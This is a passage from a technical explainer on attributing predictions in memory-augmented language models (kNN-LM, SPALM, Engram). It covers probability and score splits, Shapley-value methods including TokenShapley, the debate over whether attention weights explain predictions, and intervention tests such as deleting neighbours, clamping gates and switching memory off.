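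1. Find the direction in the code. Look for the line that applies the gate and see which source it multiplies, then record the memory weight next to the raw value. The range and the neutral value belong in the same note, because 0.6 is a large gate in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a reduction in TransMem.

2. Check whether the gate is one number or a vector, and how many gates each token has. Averaging 512 dimensions, or eight separate gates, can hide the only one that changed. If an average is necessary, the spread should go with it.

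3. Compare each value with the average for its own layer, stream and dimension, taken over a few thousand tokens of similar text. On HotpotQA, a TransMem gate of 1.5 is below average at layer 32, while 0.8 is above average at layer 35. If the differences from these averages are tiny, the gate is close to a constant and can't explain why one token differs from another.

4. For designs that add memory to the hidden state, log the length of the gated vector divided by the length of the hidden state. For SPALM, log the lengths of the memory vector and the local state. Without these figures, a gate of 0.0004 and one of 0.5 are equally hard to interpret.

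5. Ask how the examples were chosen. A heatmap is more convincing if the researchers fixed the gate and the passages before looking at the values, and if they also show what the other gates did on the same text. A few passages drawn at random are a useful addition to any striking example, because they show how often the gate opens where there is no name or set phrase at all.

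## Calculating how much each neighbour and each source contributed

The gate sets how strongly a model weights its memory, but the memory's contribution to a particular word also depends on which tokens were retrieved and on the probability the base model already gave that word. For kNN-LM, anyone with the log can calculate this contribution exactly. For SPALM, an exact calculation is possible for the comparison between two words, and for Engram, only up to the layer where the memory enters.

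### Splitting a probability in kNN-LM

kNN-LM adds probabilities, so a token's final probability is already a sum, with one term for the base model and one for each neighbour that carries the token:

$$p(y\mid x)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\,:\,v_i=y}\lambda\,r_i .$$

In an invented example, the target is "Boeing", the base model gives it a probability of 0.08, the memory weight $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the search returns four neighbours.

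| Source | Weight within the memory | Calculation | Contribution to "Boeing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.75 × 0.08 | 0.060 |
| Neighbour 1, "Boeing" | 0.4 | 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.100 |
| Neighbour 2, "Boeing" | 0.3 | 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Neighbour 3, "Airbus" | 0.2 | – | 0 |
| Neighbour 4, "the" | 0.1 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.7 | 0.235 |

Memory supplies 0.175 of the 0.235, or 74 percent, and the first neighbour alone supplies 43 percent. Someone who knew only the memory weight would probably have guessed that all four neighbours together supplied 25 percent.

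The memory's share of a token's probability is

$$\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)}{\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)},$$

which equals $\lambda$ only when the neighbours and the base model give the token the same probability. With $\lambda=0.25$, memory supplies more than half as soon as the neighbours give the token over three times the base model's probability.

Khandelwal and colleagues report both probabilities for five passages, so the same calculation can be applied to real predictions. This table assumes the weight of 0.25 that they found best for WikiText-103.

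| Target | Probability from neighbours | Probability from base model | Final probability | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour | 0.995 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 93% |
| development | 0.998 | 0.124 | 0.34 | 73% |
| develops | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 60% |
| Carmen | 0.624 | 0.167 | 0.28 | 55% |
| 1998 | 0.959 | 0.503 | 0.62 | 39% |

The memory weight is the same in every row, but memory's share of the final probability ranges from 39 to 93 percent. The neighbours gave "1998" a probability close to 1, but the base model already gave it an even chance, so the neighbours' share is the smallest of the five. For "develops", memory supplies 60 percent of the final probability, but that probability is very small. A report should therefore always give the final probability beside the share.

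Because the terms add, a person can total them by article, or in any other grouping, to see how much one source text supplied. The base model's term is harder to interpret because the datastore in these experiments holds the base model's own training text, so some of the base model's 0.06 for "Boeing" may also come from the same passages. The split separates what came through retrieval from what came through the base model, but the same passage can contribute through both.

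Memory's share of the final probability also differs from the benefit of retrieval. In the invented case, memory supplies 0.175 of the probability of "Boeing" but raises it by only 0.155, from 0.08 to 0.235. The difference arises because mixing in the neighbours also cuts the base model's term from 0.08 to 0.06. If the neighbours had given "Boeing" a probability of 0.04, memory would still have supplied 14 percent of the final probability, although retrieval would have lowered that probability to 0.07. A share can't be negative, so only the retrieval gain can show that retrieval lowered the probability.

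To explain why one token ranked above another, a person has to calculate the split for both. Suppose the base model gives "Airbus" a probability of 0.30. Its total is then $0.75\times0.30+0.25\times0.2=0.275$, so it ranks above "Boeing" even though most of the retrieved weight was on "Boeing".

### Splitting a score in SPALM

Yogatama and colleagues mix vectors before the softmax, so SPALM has no memory probability and local probability to add up. The quantity that splits is the score. Write $w_y$ for the output embedding of token $y$, and take the gate as a single number for now. The score is the inner product of $w_y$ with the mixed vector $z$:

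$$s(y)=w_y^{\top}z=g\,w_y^{\top}h+(1-g)\,w_y^{\top}m .$$

The term with $h$ is the local part and the term with $m$ is the memory part. Since $m$ is a weighted sum of neighbour embeddings, the memory part splits into one term per neighbour, $(1-g)\,a_k\,w_y^{\top}y_k$.

It is tempting to divide each part by the total and report percentages, as for kNN-LM. That doesn't work, because the softmax ignores anything that all scores have in common. If every token's score rose by 100, the probabilities would stay the same, but the percentages would change completely. What determines the outcome is the difference between two tokens' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

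$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{p(y')}=g\,(w_y-w_{y'})^{\top}h+(1-g)\,(w_y-w_{y'})^{\top}m .$$

A two-dimensional example shows how much the two readings can differ. Let $h=(6,4)$ and $m=(1,2)$, with the target's embedding at $(1,2)$ and a rival's at $(2,1)$.

| | Inner product with $h$ | Inner product with $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 14 | 5 |
| Rival | 16 | 4 |
| Target's lead | −2 | +1 |

The target's lead is $-2g+(1-g)=1-3g$, so it wins only if $g$ is below one third, which means the memory weight is above two thirds. At $g=0.5$, where the two sources have equal weight, the rival wins by half a point. If these were the only two words, the rival's probability would be 62 percent.

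At that gate value the target's score is 9.5, of which 7 comes from the local state. In a percentage split, the local state would account for 74 percent of the target's score, even though it adds more to the rival's score than to the target's.

In this example every neighbour carries the target token, so $m$ is identical to the target's embedding. The model still predicts the wrong word with an even gate, mostly because the local state is about 7.2 units long and the memory vector only about 2.2. Because $m$ is an average of word embeddings, it can't be longer than the longest embedding among the neighbours, and it gets shorter when they point in different directions. SPALM's equations put no comparable limit on $h$. A longer local state with the same direction produces larger score differences between words, so the gate has to be lower for memory to change the prediction.

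#### What the split assigns to individual neighbours

SPALM's attention does not depend on distance, so identical tokens receive identical weights. In the Boeing case, kNN-LM gave the two "Boeing" entries weights of 0.4 and 0.3 because one stored context was closer than the other, but SPALM would weight them equally. SPALM's weights can therefore be used to calculate how much the word "Boeing" contributed, but not which of the two source passages contributed more.

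The memory part also depends on the local state. Suppose $h$ and the embeddings stay the same, but three neighbours carry the target and one carries the rival. The attention scores are 14 for each target neighbour and 16 for the rival, so after exponentiation the single rival neighbour gets 71 percent of the attention. The memory vector becomes roughly $(1.71,\,1.29)$, and the target's lead from memory falls from $+1$ to $-0.42$. Both parts now favour the rival, so no gate value can put the target ahead, although three of the four neighbours were right. An explainer who saw only the negative memory part would probably blame the search, but the local state caused the problem by giving most of the attention to the one wrong neighbour. Recording the attention weights next to the neighbour tokens would help avoid this mistake.

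Two details of the implementation affect the calculation. If the gate is a vector, as Yogatama and colleagues' plots suggest, each dimension has its own $g$. The split remains exact, but the products must be calculated for each dimension and then summed. Their word-level models also use an adaptive softmax, which groups the vocabulary by frequency and predicts a rare word by first predicting its group and then the word within it. The simple difference of scores holds for two words in the same group. Comparing a common word with a rare one also involves the probability of the group, which depends on $z$ in a way that doesn't split into a local and a memory term. Yogatama and colleagues mention the adaptive softmax only for word-level models, so this complication shouldn't affect enwik8, which has 256 symbols.

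### Where the split ends in Engram

Before it is added to the streams, Engram's contribution splits as cleanly as SPALM's. The value matrix acts on each retrieved row separately, so the value vector is a sum over those rows. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the vector added to each stream is the sum of 24 terms, one per row, all scaled by the same gate. In the original Engram, a short convolution step also rescales the gated values and passes the result through a nonlinear function, so the split breaks down inside the module. DeepSeek left out the convolution, whose gains did not justify the added complexity according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report on the model.

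In every version, this additive split fails in the layers above. In the design Cheng and colleagues describe, the sum of hidden state and memory goes into attention and then into a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. These layers are nonlinear, so their output for the sum generally differs from the sum of their outputs for each part. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 5, and otherwise outputs zero. If the hidden state supplies 3 and the memory supplies 3, the output is 1. Either alone would have produced zero, so the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of that 1 belongs to memory.

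The addition can also change which subnetworks process the token and what later positions receive through attention. In models with two memory layers, the model calculates the second gate from a hidden state that already includes the first layer's addition, so a lookup at layer 2 can change how much memory enters at layer 15.

What remains is an estimate of the size of each addition. Chen and colleagues define the importance of a lookup as

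$$I_{t,j}=G_t\,\tau_j\,\lVert e_{t,j}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $G_t$ is the gate energy at position $t$, $\lVert e_{t,j}\rVert$ is the length of the row fetched from table $j$, and $\tau_j$ measures how much the value matrix typically enlarges rows from that table. They derived it to predict how much damage a coarsely stored row would do. If a row's direction is treated as random, the same product also estimates the squared length of what the row adds across the four streams.

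This formula gives the size of an addition but not its direction, so a large value doesn't indicate which word the row supported. Chen and colleagues call it "a local proxy rather than a task loss". It predicted PopQA accuracy well in their storage experiment. When the current gate chose which 41 percent of lookups to refine, the formula predicted that this would remove 93 percent of the error that refining every lookup would remove, and measured accuracy recovered 96 percent of the corresponding gap. When the lookups were chosen at random, both figures were 41 percent. The prediction was furthest off when they replaced the current gate with the row's usual gate (70 percent predicted, 58 percent measured).

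An inspector with limited time can use the estimate to pick out the most important lookups and start with those. On ordinary English text, the top 10 percent of DeepSeek's lookups account for 48 percent of the total importance at layer 2 and 69 percent at layer 15.

### Shapley values

When sources interact, as in the example with the threshold of 5, a standard way to divide the result among them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Sources are added one at a time, and a source's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it is added, taken over all possible orders. In the threshold example, whichever of the two sources is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each is last in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

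For $N$ sources forming a set $D$, with $v(S)$ as the result that a subset $S$ produces, the value of source $z$ is

$$\phi_z=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\bigr] .$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $z$. The values add up to the difference between the result with every source and the result with none. If the result is a sum with one term per source, each source makes the same difference in every order, so its Shapley value is its own term.

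kNN-LM's neighbours would be of that kind if their weights were fixed. But the weights have to sum to one, so they change whenever a neighbour is missing. Take the Boeing case again, pretend that the four neighbours are the whole datastore, and let $v(S)$ be the share of the weight in $S$ that is on "Boeing", with zero for an empty set. The table compares the direct split of the neighbours' 0.7 with two sets of Shapley values. The last column uses a cruder $v$, which is 1 if the nearest neighbour in $S$ carries "Boeing" and 0 otherwise.

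| Neighbour | Direct split | Shapley value, share of weight | Shapley value, nearest neighbour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Boeing, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.452 | 0.5 |
| Airbus, 0.2 | 0 | −0.163 | 0 |
| the, 0.1 | 0 | −0.084 | 0 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.700 | 1.0 |

The direct split gives "Airbus" zero because it added nothing to the probability of "Boeing". Its Shapley value is negative because its presence takes weight away from the "Boeing" entries. Both calculations are exact. They disagree because the direct split breaks down the sum that the model computed, while the Shapley value averages an entry's effect over many smaller datastores that the model never used. The direct split is simpler and easier to defend as an account of where a probability came from. The Shapley value is more useful for finding which stored entries are helpful or harmful to keep.

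Four neighbours have 16 subsets, but 1,024 neighbours have $2^{1024}$, which is too many to list. Lyu (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, found a shortcut for predictors that take a weighted average, including those that output probabilities, as kNN-LM's neighbours do. A subset affects such a prediction only through two numbers: the total weight of its nearest neighbours and their total weighted target. The algorithm can therefore group subsets that share both numbers, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the datastore.

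The usual alternative is to try random subsets and average the results. Lyu compared the two methods with equal computing time on datasets of up to 100,000 entries and found that the random method's ranking agreed less with the exact one as the dataset grew. This suggests that the random method may be unreliable for datastores of 100 million entries, although Lyu didn't test one that large. The exact method is also limited, because its computing time depends on how precisely it represents the weights, and Lyu proved that this dependence can't be removed in general.

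### TokenShapley

A team from TikTok and Princeton published *TokenShapley* in July 2025. It uses Shapley values to work out which words in the documents in a language model's prompt a particular word of its answer came from.

The method builds a small datastore from the documents, with one entry for each token. The entry's key is a vector for the words before the token, and its value is the token itself. To explain a word in the answer, the method encodes the question plus the answer up to that word and searches for the nearest entries. The document tokens share the credit for the word. To value a set of tokens $S$, the method takes the set's $K$ nearest entries and gives closer entries more weight. The set has a value of 1 if the answer word gets at least as much weight as all other words combined, and 0 otherwise.

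An entry can change the value only if it is among the $K$ nearest in the set and changes the result of the vote, so the computation counts, for each entry, the subsets of each size in which it would do both. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) gives a method that computes these counts step by step, in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, provided that the weights are rounded to a fixed set of levels. The method then adds up the token values within each sentence or passage. This is valid because Shapley values for several answer words can be summed.

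In all their experiments the researchers set $K$ to 1 and updated only the ten nearest entries. With $K=1$ only one entry votes, so the weights no longer matter. The last column of the Boeing table shows this case, with the two "Boeing" entries getting equal credit despite their different distances. If "Airbus" had been the nearest entry, it would have received $-2/3$ and each "Boeing" entry $1/3$. The total would have been zero because the nearest neighbour would have been wrong.

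The table shows the main results, which are for Llama-3-8B except for one set of Natural Questions figures, for which the paper doesn't name the model. Hidden-state similarity compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the documents. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences, measures how the model's probability for its own answer changes, and fits a linear formula to the results.

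| Dataset and measure | TokenShapley | Hidden-state similarity | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, correct passage | 92.5% | 83.9% | – |
| Verifiability-Granular, correct passage | 82.2% | 70.8% | – |
| KV Retrieval, correct entry | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, F1 for five sentences | 0.417 | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| CNN/DailyMail, drop in log-probability | 1.01 | 0.72 | 1.38 |

The main claimed improvement, 11 to 23 percent, matches the differences from hidden-state similarity on Verifiability-Granular, a set of 197 examples. The researchers measured those differences against their own reimplementation of hidden-state similarity. They also quote the method's originally published scores for two other models, Mistral and Yi. The advantage over those scores is about 7 points on Verifiability-Granular and 2 on QuoteSum. KV Retrieval involves finding a matching key in a list,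 and the researchers note that plain string matching would also score 100 percent.

#### Which predictor the values explain

Shapley values explain whatever $v$ computes, which here is a nearest-neighbour vote. The language model that wrote the answer took no part in that vote; it processed the documents through self-attention and had no datastore. The vectors also seem to come from a different model, since *TokenShapley* attributes them to an "embedding model" and gives their size as 768, whereas Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions (though another passage refers to the language model's own hidden state). Using the language model's own vectors would bring the vote closer to the model, but the vote would still be a different predictor.

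The first four datasets can't be used to tell whether this matters, because they test whether the method finds a passage that supports the answer. The model may have used that passage, or it may have already known the answer. One question in the Natural Questions test is who had the most wins in the NFL, the American football league. The method gives 16.8 to the sentence that credits Tom Brady with 220 wins, but it also gives 2.83 to a sentence about another quarterback, Peyton Manning, that contains "record for wins". The researchers suspect that the similar wording caused this false match, and there is no evidence that the language model relied on the Manning sentence.

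CNN/DailyMail is the only one of the five tests that involves the language model's behaviour. The researchers removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less probable the model's original summary became. Removing TokenShapley's choices caused a larger drop than removing those of hidden-state similarity, so the nearest-neighbour vote does track the model to some extent. Removing ContextCite's choices caused a larger drop still, 1.38 compared with TokenShapley's 1.01 for Llama-3 and 1.48 compared with 1.33 for Mistral. The researchers point out that ContextCite optimises this measure directly. This gives it an advantage in the comparison, but it is also the reason to prefer ContextCite, since the measure is about the model that the user asked about. With 8 random removals instead of 64, ContextCite did worse than TokenShapley on both models, so the nearest-neighbour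 vote may be a reasonable choice when running the language model repeatedly would take too much compute.

The objection is weaker for kNN-LM, whose final probability includes a vote of the neighbours. Shapley values calculated with the model's own keys, distances and temperature would therefore describe part of the model's actual computation. They would leave out the base model's term, which has to be added back with its weight of $1-\lambda$.

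For an ordinary language model, the alternative is to let $v$ be the model's own output, which requires running the model on many subsets of the text. *TextGenSHAP* (2024) reports cutting the time for Shapley-style explanations of single tokens from hours to minutes. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2026) also scores each subset by the model's log-probabilities for its original answer, but chooses the next subset based on which segments have looked relevant so far. It needed up to 30 percent fewer model runs than existing approaches, and its attributions were at least as good.

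## Testing the explanation by changing the neighbours and the gate

A log of neighbours, gates and contributions describes one run of the model. To claim that SPALM predicted "Warren" because it retrieved "Warren", a person also has to know what it would have predicted without retrieving it, which the log doesn't show. Suppose two SPALM models both retrieve "Warren" four times after "Elizabeth" and set the gate to 0.5. With memory off, the first still gives "Warren" a probability of 0.95, but the second gives it 0.02. Only the second model's prediction depended on memory, although both had the same neighbours and gate. Telling them apart requires changing the neighbours or the gate and running the prediction again.

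### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about attention weights, which also look like a record of what a model used. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify a text or answer questions about it. In most of them, a recurrent network produces a hidden state for each word, attention gives each word a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average of the hidden states. Papers often displayed these weights as a heatmap and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

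Jain and Wallace argued that if the heatmaps were right, removing a word with a large weight should change the prediction more than removing one with a small weight. They deleted each word in turn and compared the effects with the weights using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for identical order. For the recurrent models, the average τ ranged from −0.01 to 0.47 across the datasets.

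They also argued that very different weights should produce a different prediction. To test this, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the model's own that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found some. For one negative film review, the model's own weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight "was", but the output is 0.01 in both cases. Someone who saw only the alternative weights would give a different reason for the same prediction.

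Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the deletion results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would produce the replacements. Alternatives are also easy to find when the output is a single number and a typical film review has 179 words to reweight. Even if a second explanation exists, the one given by the model's own weights may still be correct.

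They backed this up by training a simpler network that processes each word separately, with fixed attention weights that it did not learn itself. If the original model's weights were arbitrary, they should have helped this network no more than any others. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler network reached an F1 score of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to produce misleading ones.

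However, that misleading model also supports the other side. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights, and this often worked. They concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the one faithful explanation. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, so some of their findings may not apply to a different kind of model.

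### Which arguments apply to neighbours and gates

The argument about alternative weights is much weaker for neighbour tokens. A recurrent network carries information along the text, so the hidden state at "was" may already include the effect of "waste". This probably explains why weight could move between the two words without changing the prediction. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and deletion effects rose by about 0.375 on average. A neighbour token is similar to a word in that encoder, because its vector represents only that token. In kNN-LM, moving weight from "Boeing" to "the" always lowers the probability of "Boeing".

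The argument does apply to neighbours that carry the same token. In the Boeing example, kNN-LM retrieved two "Boeing" entries with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The final probability stays at 0.235 if the weights are swapped or the total of 0.7 is divided between them in any other way. The weights are therefore evidence that retrieved "Boeing" entries raised the probability, but poor evidence that the increase came from one article and not the other.

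The argument about alternative weights applies fully to gates. If the local state and the neighbours in SPALM both favour the same word, every gate value produces that word, so the value can't explain the choice, though it may still affect the word's probability. A language model predicts probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so its whole output is harder to reproduce by accident than a single number. A test should therefore compare the full distributions as well as the top word.

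The objection that the parts were trained together applies to SPALM and Engram, whose gates were trained with the rest of the model. Setting a gate to 0.9 where the model would have produced 0.2 creates a combination that may never have occurred in training. The objection mostly doesn't apply to kNN-LM, because its base model finished training before anyone chose a memory weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest checking whether attention weights are useful at all. They trained models with equal attention weights on every word, and on two news classification datasets the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." Similarly, a gate doesn't explain a model's predictions if a constant could replace it without making them worse.

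### Deleting a neighbour

The deletion test removes one neighbour and recalculates the prediction. According to the accounting, the first neighbour in the Boeing example contributes 0.10 of the 0.235 probability. Deleting it lowers the probability to 0.185, a drop of only half that contribution.

The missing half comes from renormalisation. The neighbour weights have to sum to one, so the other three grow when the first is gone. Their weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and the remaining "Boeing" entry recovers part of the loss. In general, if the deleted neighbour has weight $r$ and the neighbours that carry its token have total weight $P$, the token's probability falls by

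$$\lambda\,r\,\frac{1-P}{1-r}.$$

Deleting the first neighbour lowers the token's probability by $0.25\times0.4\times0.3/0.6=0.05$. This drop equals the credited $\lambda r$ only if no other neighbour carries the token, and it is zero if every neighbour does.

The search may also fill the empty place. Suppose the fifth-nearest entry is another "Boeing", with a raw weight of 0.08 on the same scale as the other four. The "Boeing" entries now have 0.38 of the total weight of 0.68, or 56 percent, so the final probability is about 0.200, a drop of only 0.035.

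| Change to the neighbours | Memory's probability for "Boeing" | Final probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.235 | – |
| Delete neighbour 1 | 0.50 | 0.185 | −0.050 |
| Delete neighbour 1; another "Boeing" takes its place | 0.56 | 0.200 | −0.035 |
| Delete neighbour 1; "the" takes its place | 0.44 | 0.170 | −0.065 |
| Delete both "Boeing" neighbours | 0 | 0.060 | −0.175 |
| Delete "Airbus" | 0.875 | 0.279 | +0.044 |
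| Change neighbour 1 from "Boeing" to "Airbus" | 0.30 | 0.135 | −0.100 |

Deleting one neighbour and keeping the other three fixed shows what the deleted one added to that set. If the next nearest entry takes its place, the test instead shows what the model would have predicted if the deleted entry had never been in the datastore. Logging a few neighbours beyond the $k$ that the model used makes this replacement possible without another search.

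Both runs must use the same text, including the words before the target. If the model writes its own continuation, one changed word alters the context for everything after it, and the two runs soon stop being comparable. With the text fixed, deleting a neighbour in kNN-LM or SPALM affects only the position where it is deleted, because neither model passes retrieved tokens on to later positions. The main measurement is the change in the target's log-probability, reported alongside the change for its closest competing token.

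The most likely mistake is to delete neighbours one at a time and conclude that none of them mattered. Deleting the two "Boeing" entries separately causes drops of 0.050 and 0.032, but deleting both together causes a drop of 0.175. The problem is worse in SPALM, where the memory vector stays the same after one, two or three deletions if all four neighbours are "Warren". Someone who tested each neighbour separately would give all four a score of zero, even if the model couldn't have predicted the name without them. The remedy is to delete all neighbours with the same token together and then, if the source matters, all those from the same article.

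Deleting a passage shows what the lookup contributed to the prediction. The base model may have trained on the same passage, so the deletion can't show what the prediction would have been if the article had never existed.

### Replacing a neighbour's token

This test changes a neighbour's token but keeps its key and distance. Because kNN-LM weights depend only on distance, all four weights stay the same. Changing the first neighbour from "Boeing" to "Airbus" lowers the probability of "Boeing" from 0.235 to 0.135, which is exactly the 0.10 attributed to that neighbour in the accounting. The accounting therefore measures the effect of giving this entry another token, but not the effect of removing the entry.

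The choice of replacement word affects how much the gap between "Airbus" and "Boeing" changes. If the base model gives "Airbus" a probability of 0.30, the same change raises the final probability of "Airbus" from 0.275 to 0.375, and its lead over "Boeing" grows from 0.04 to 0.24. With an unrelated word as the replacement, "Boeing" would still lose 0.10, but "Airbus" would stay at 0.275. An unrelated word is better for measuring how much the original token helped, while a rival such as "Airbus" is better for testing whether the memory can change which word is most probable.

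Changing one neighbour token in SPALM also changes the attention weights on the other neighbours, because attention depends on the tokens. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, all four neighbours carry the target, and the local state slightly favours a rival. With a gate of 0.25, the target has a probability of 56 percent if these are the only two words. Changing one neighbour to the rival gives that neighbour 71 percent of the attention, and the target's probability falls to 31 percent. Freezing the attention weights at their old values isolates the effect of the token itself. The target's lead from memory then falls only from 1 to 0.5, and its probability is 47 percent. A report should state whether the model recalculated its attention, because the two tests measure different things.

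Replacing a "Warren" entry with another "Warren" entry from an unrelated article is a useful check on the program, because SPALM's prediction shouldn't change. If it does, the program is probably using something other than the neighbour token, or the test has altered something by accident.

### Clamping the gate

Gate clamping replaces the learned gate with a fixed value. For SPALM, this means keeping the local state, neighbours and memory vector the same and recording the target's log-probability at several gate values. In the two-dimensional example with four target neighbours, the winner changes at a gate of one third. If the gate was 0.2, moving it to 0.3 weakens the prediction, while moving it to 0.4 changes the winner. Testing only one value would not have revealed that threshold, so it's better to try a range.

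A natural first test is to set the gate to its average over similar text. If the prediction stays the same, the token's own gate value explains little about the prediction, even if that value stands out in the heatmap. Extreme values are less informative. On enwik8, SPALM's gate is mostly close to 1, so clamping it to 0 would make the model predict from memory alone, which it rarely had to do in training. Bad predictions would then mostly reflect the unusual setting. Using gate values from other positions in the same text keeps the test closer to normal use.

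#### Forcing a summariser to stop copying

Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, first analysed a gate and then forced it, which makes their study a useful model for this kind of work. They used a summariser from 2017 called the pointer-generator. At each word, it mixes a distribution over the words of the article with a distribution over its vocabulary:

$$p(w)=(1-s)\,p_{\text{article}}(w)+s\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w).$$

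This mixture has the same form as kNN-LM's, but with a learned switch $s$ in place of the constant. When $s$ is low, the model mostly copies from the article it is summarising, which takes the place of kNN-LM's datastore.

On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the switch value averaged 0.204 overall and 0.915 at the end of sentences. Part of speech alone explained 59 percent of the variation in the switch value, which was low for numbers and names and high for punctuation. Of the tokens with a switch value above 0.95, 92 percent were sentence-final punctuation.

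The model can have a high switch value without writing anything new. Wilber and colleagues checked this by looking at the five-token sequences that ended in sentence-final punctuation. About 52 percent of those in the model's summaries also appeared word for word in the article, compared with 12 percent in the summaries that people wrote. The vocabulary distribution was often supplying a full stop that copying would have supplied anyway.

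They then raised the switch at every word while the model wrote its summary:

$$s^{*}=m+(1-m)\,s.$$

Here $m$ is the lowest value allowed for the switch. Setting it to 0.5 halves the weight on copying at each word. With this setting, the summary of an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling still consisted of wording from the article, though it repeated one sentence. The remaining copy weight helps explain why. At a typical switch value of 0.2, the copy weight drops from 0.8 to 0.4. If the copy distribution gives a word a probability of 1, that word still has a probability of at least 0.4 in the mixture, and another word can be more probable only if the vocabulary distribution gives it more than two thirds.

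At a minimum of 0.75, the model made simple substitutions, such as "deal" for "contract", and gave the number of goals as six in one sentence and three in the next. With copying switched off completely, the summary opened with an invented football match and gave the 20-year-old Sterling's age as 19. Wilber and colleagues conclude that the model can substitute words but can't paraphrase faithfully.

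The evidence from forcing the switch consists of examples from a few randomly chosen articles, with no measurement of errors over the whole test set. The model also read its own altered words as it continued, so earlier errors could have partly caused later ones. Even so, the example shows that halving a source's weight can leave the text almost unchanged, which nobody could have learned from the switch values alone.

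#### Clamping a gate inside the network

Testing Engram's gates takes more care, because clamping a gate at layer 2 also changes the gates at layer 15. Letting those later gates change gives the total effect, while holding them at their recorded values comes closer to the effect of the layer 2 gate alone. Attention also carries the change to later tokens, so the measurement has to include them.

The convolution in the original Engram adds a further complication. Cheng and colleagues add both the gated value and a convolved version of it to the hidden state. The module rescales the second version to a standard size before the convolution, so reducing a gate from 0.5 to 0.05 shrinks the first term tenfold but hardly changes the second. Setting the gate to exactly zero removes that position's value from both terms. However, with the published settings, the convolution also reads values from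 three, six and nine positions earlier, so some memory still enters at that position. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoids both problems because it has no convolution.

Cheng and colleagues tested the gate by training a smaller model without it, which was one of the three changes that increased validation loss the most. Their result shows that a context-dependent gate is useful to the model overall, whereas clamping the gate tests whether its value mattered for one prediction.

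### Switching the memory off

Switching memory off is the simplest intervention to describe, but there is more than one way to do it. In SPALM, setting the gate to 1 keeps the full local state and gives a fair prediction without memory. Deleting every neighbour without changing the gate makes the memory vector zero but still multiplies the local state by $g$. This shrinks every difference between word scores, so the model becomes less certain for reasons unrelated to the missing tokens. Engram adds memory to the hidden state, so removing the memory's output everywhere does not scale that state down.

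Yogatama and colleagues published no results from these interventions on SPALM. They compared it with separately trained models that have no datastore, which does not show how much SPALM's individual predictions depended on the retrieved tokens.

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram by suppressing the memory's output while the trained model answered benchmark questions, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. On factual knowledge benchmarks, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original performance, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, it kept 81 to 93 percent. They take this as confirmation that the memory is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

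The difference between the two groups is the strongest part of this evidence, because reading comprehension should also have fallen sharply if removing the memory had simply damaged the network. When Chen and colleagues set the memory rows of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero, the model kept a similar share of its accuracy on PopQA's factual questions, 30 percent.

However, Cheng and colleagues point out that the model never trained without its memory, so removing the memory puts the model in an unfamiliar state. They warn that this may add noise on tasks that combine several abilities, and they focus on facts and reading because the effects there were clearest. Some of the loss on factual questions may also come from this mismatch. The later layers learned to work with hidden states that included the memory's output, and they may fail to use facts stored elsewhere when that output is missing.

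#### Retraining without memory

Training another model without memory removes the mismatch, but like SPALM's baselines, it tests whether having a memory improves a model rather than how much this model depends on its memory. Cheng and colleagues compared their 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a model that had no memory but the same number of parameters and the same computation per token. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 3.3 points higher on DROP, which asks questions about a given passage. Its advantage on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was larger, at 5.0 points.

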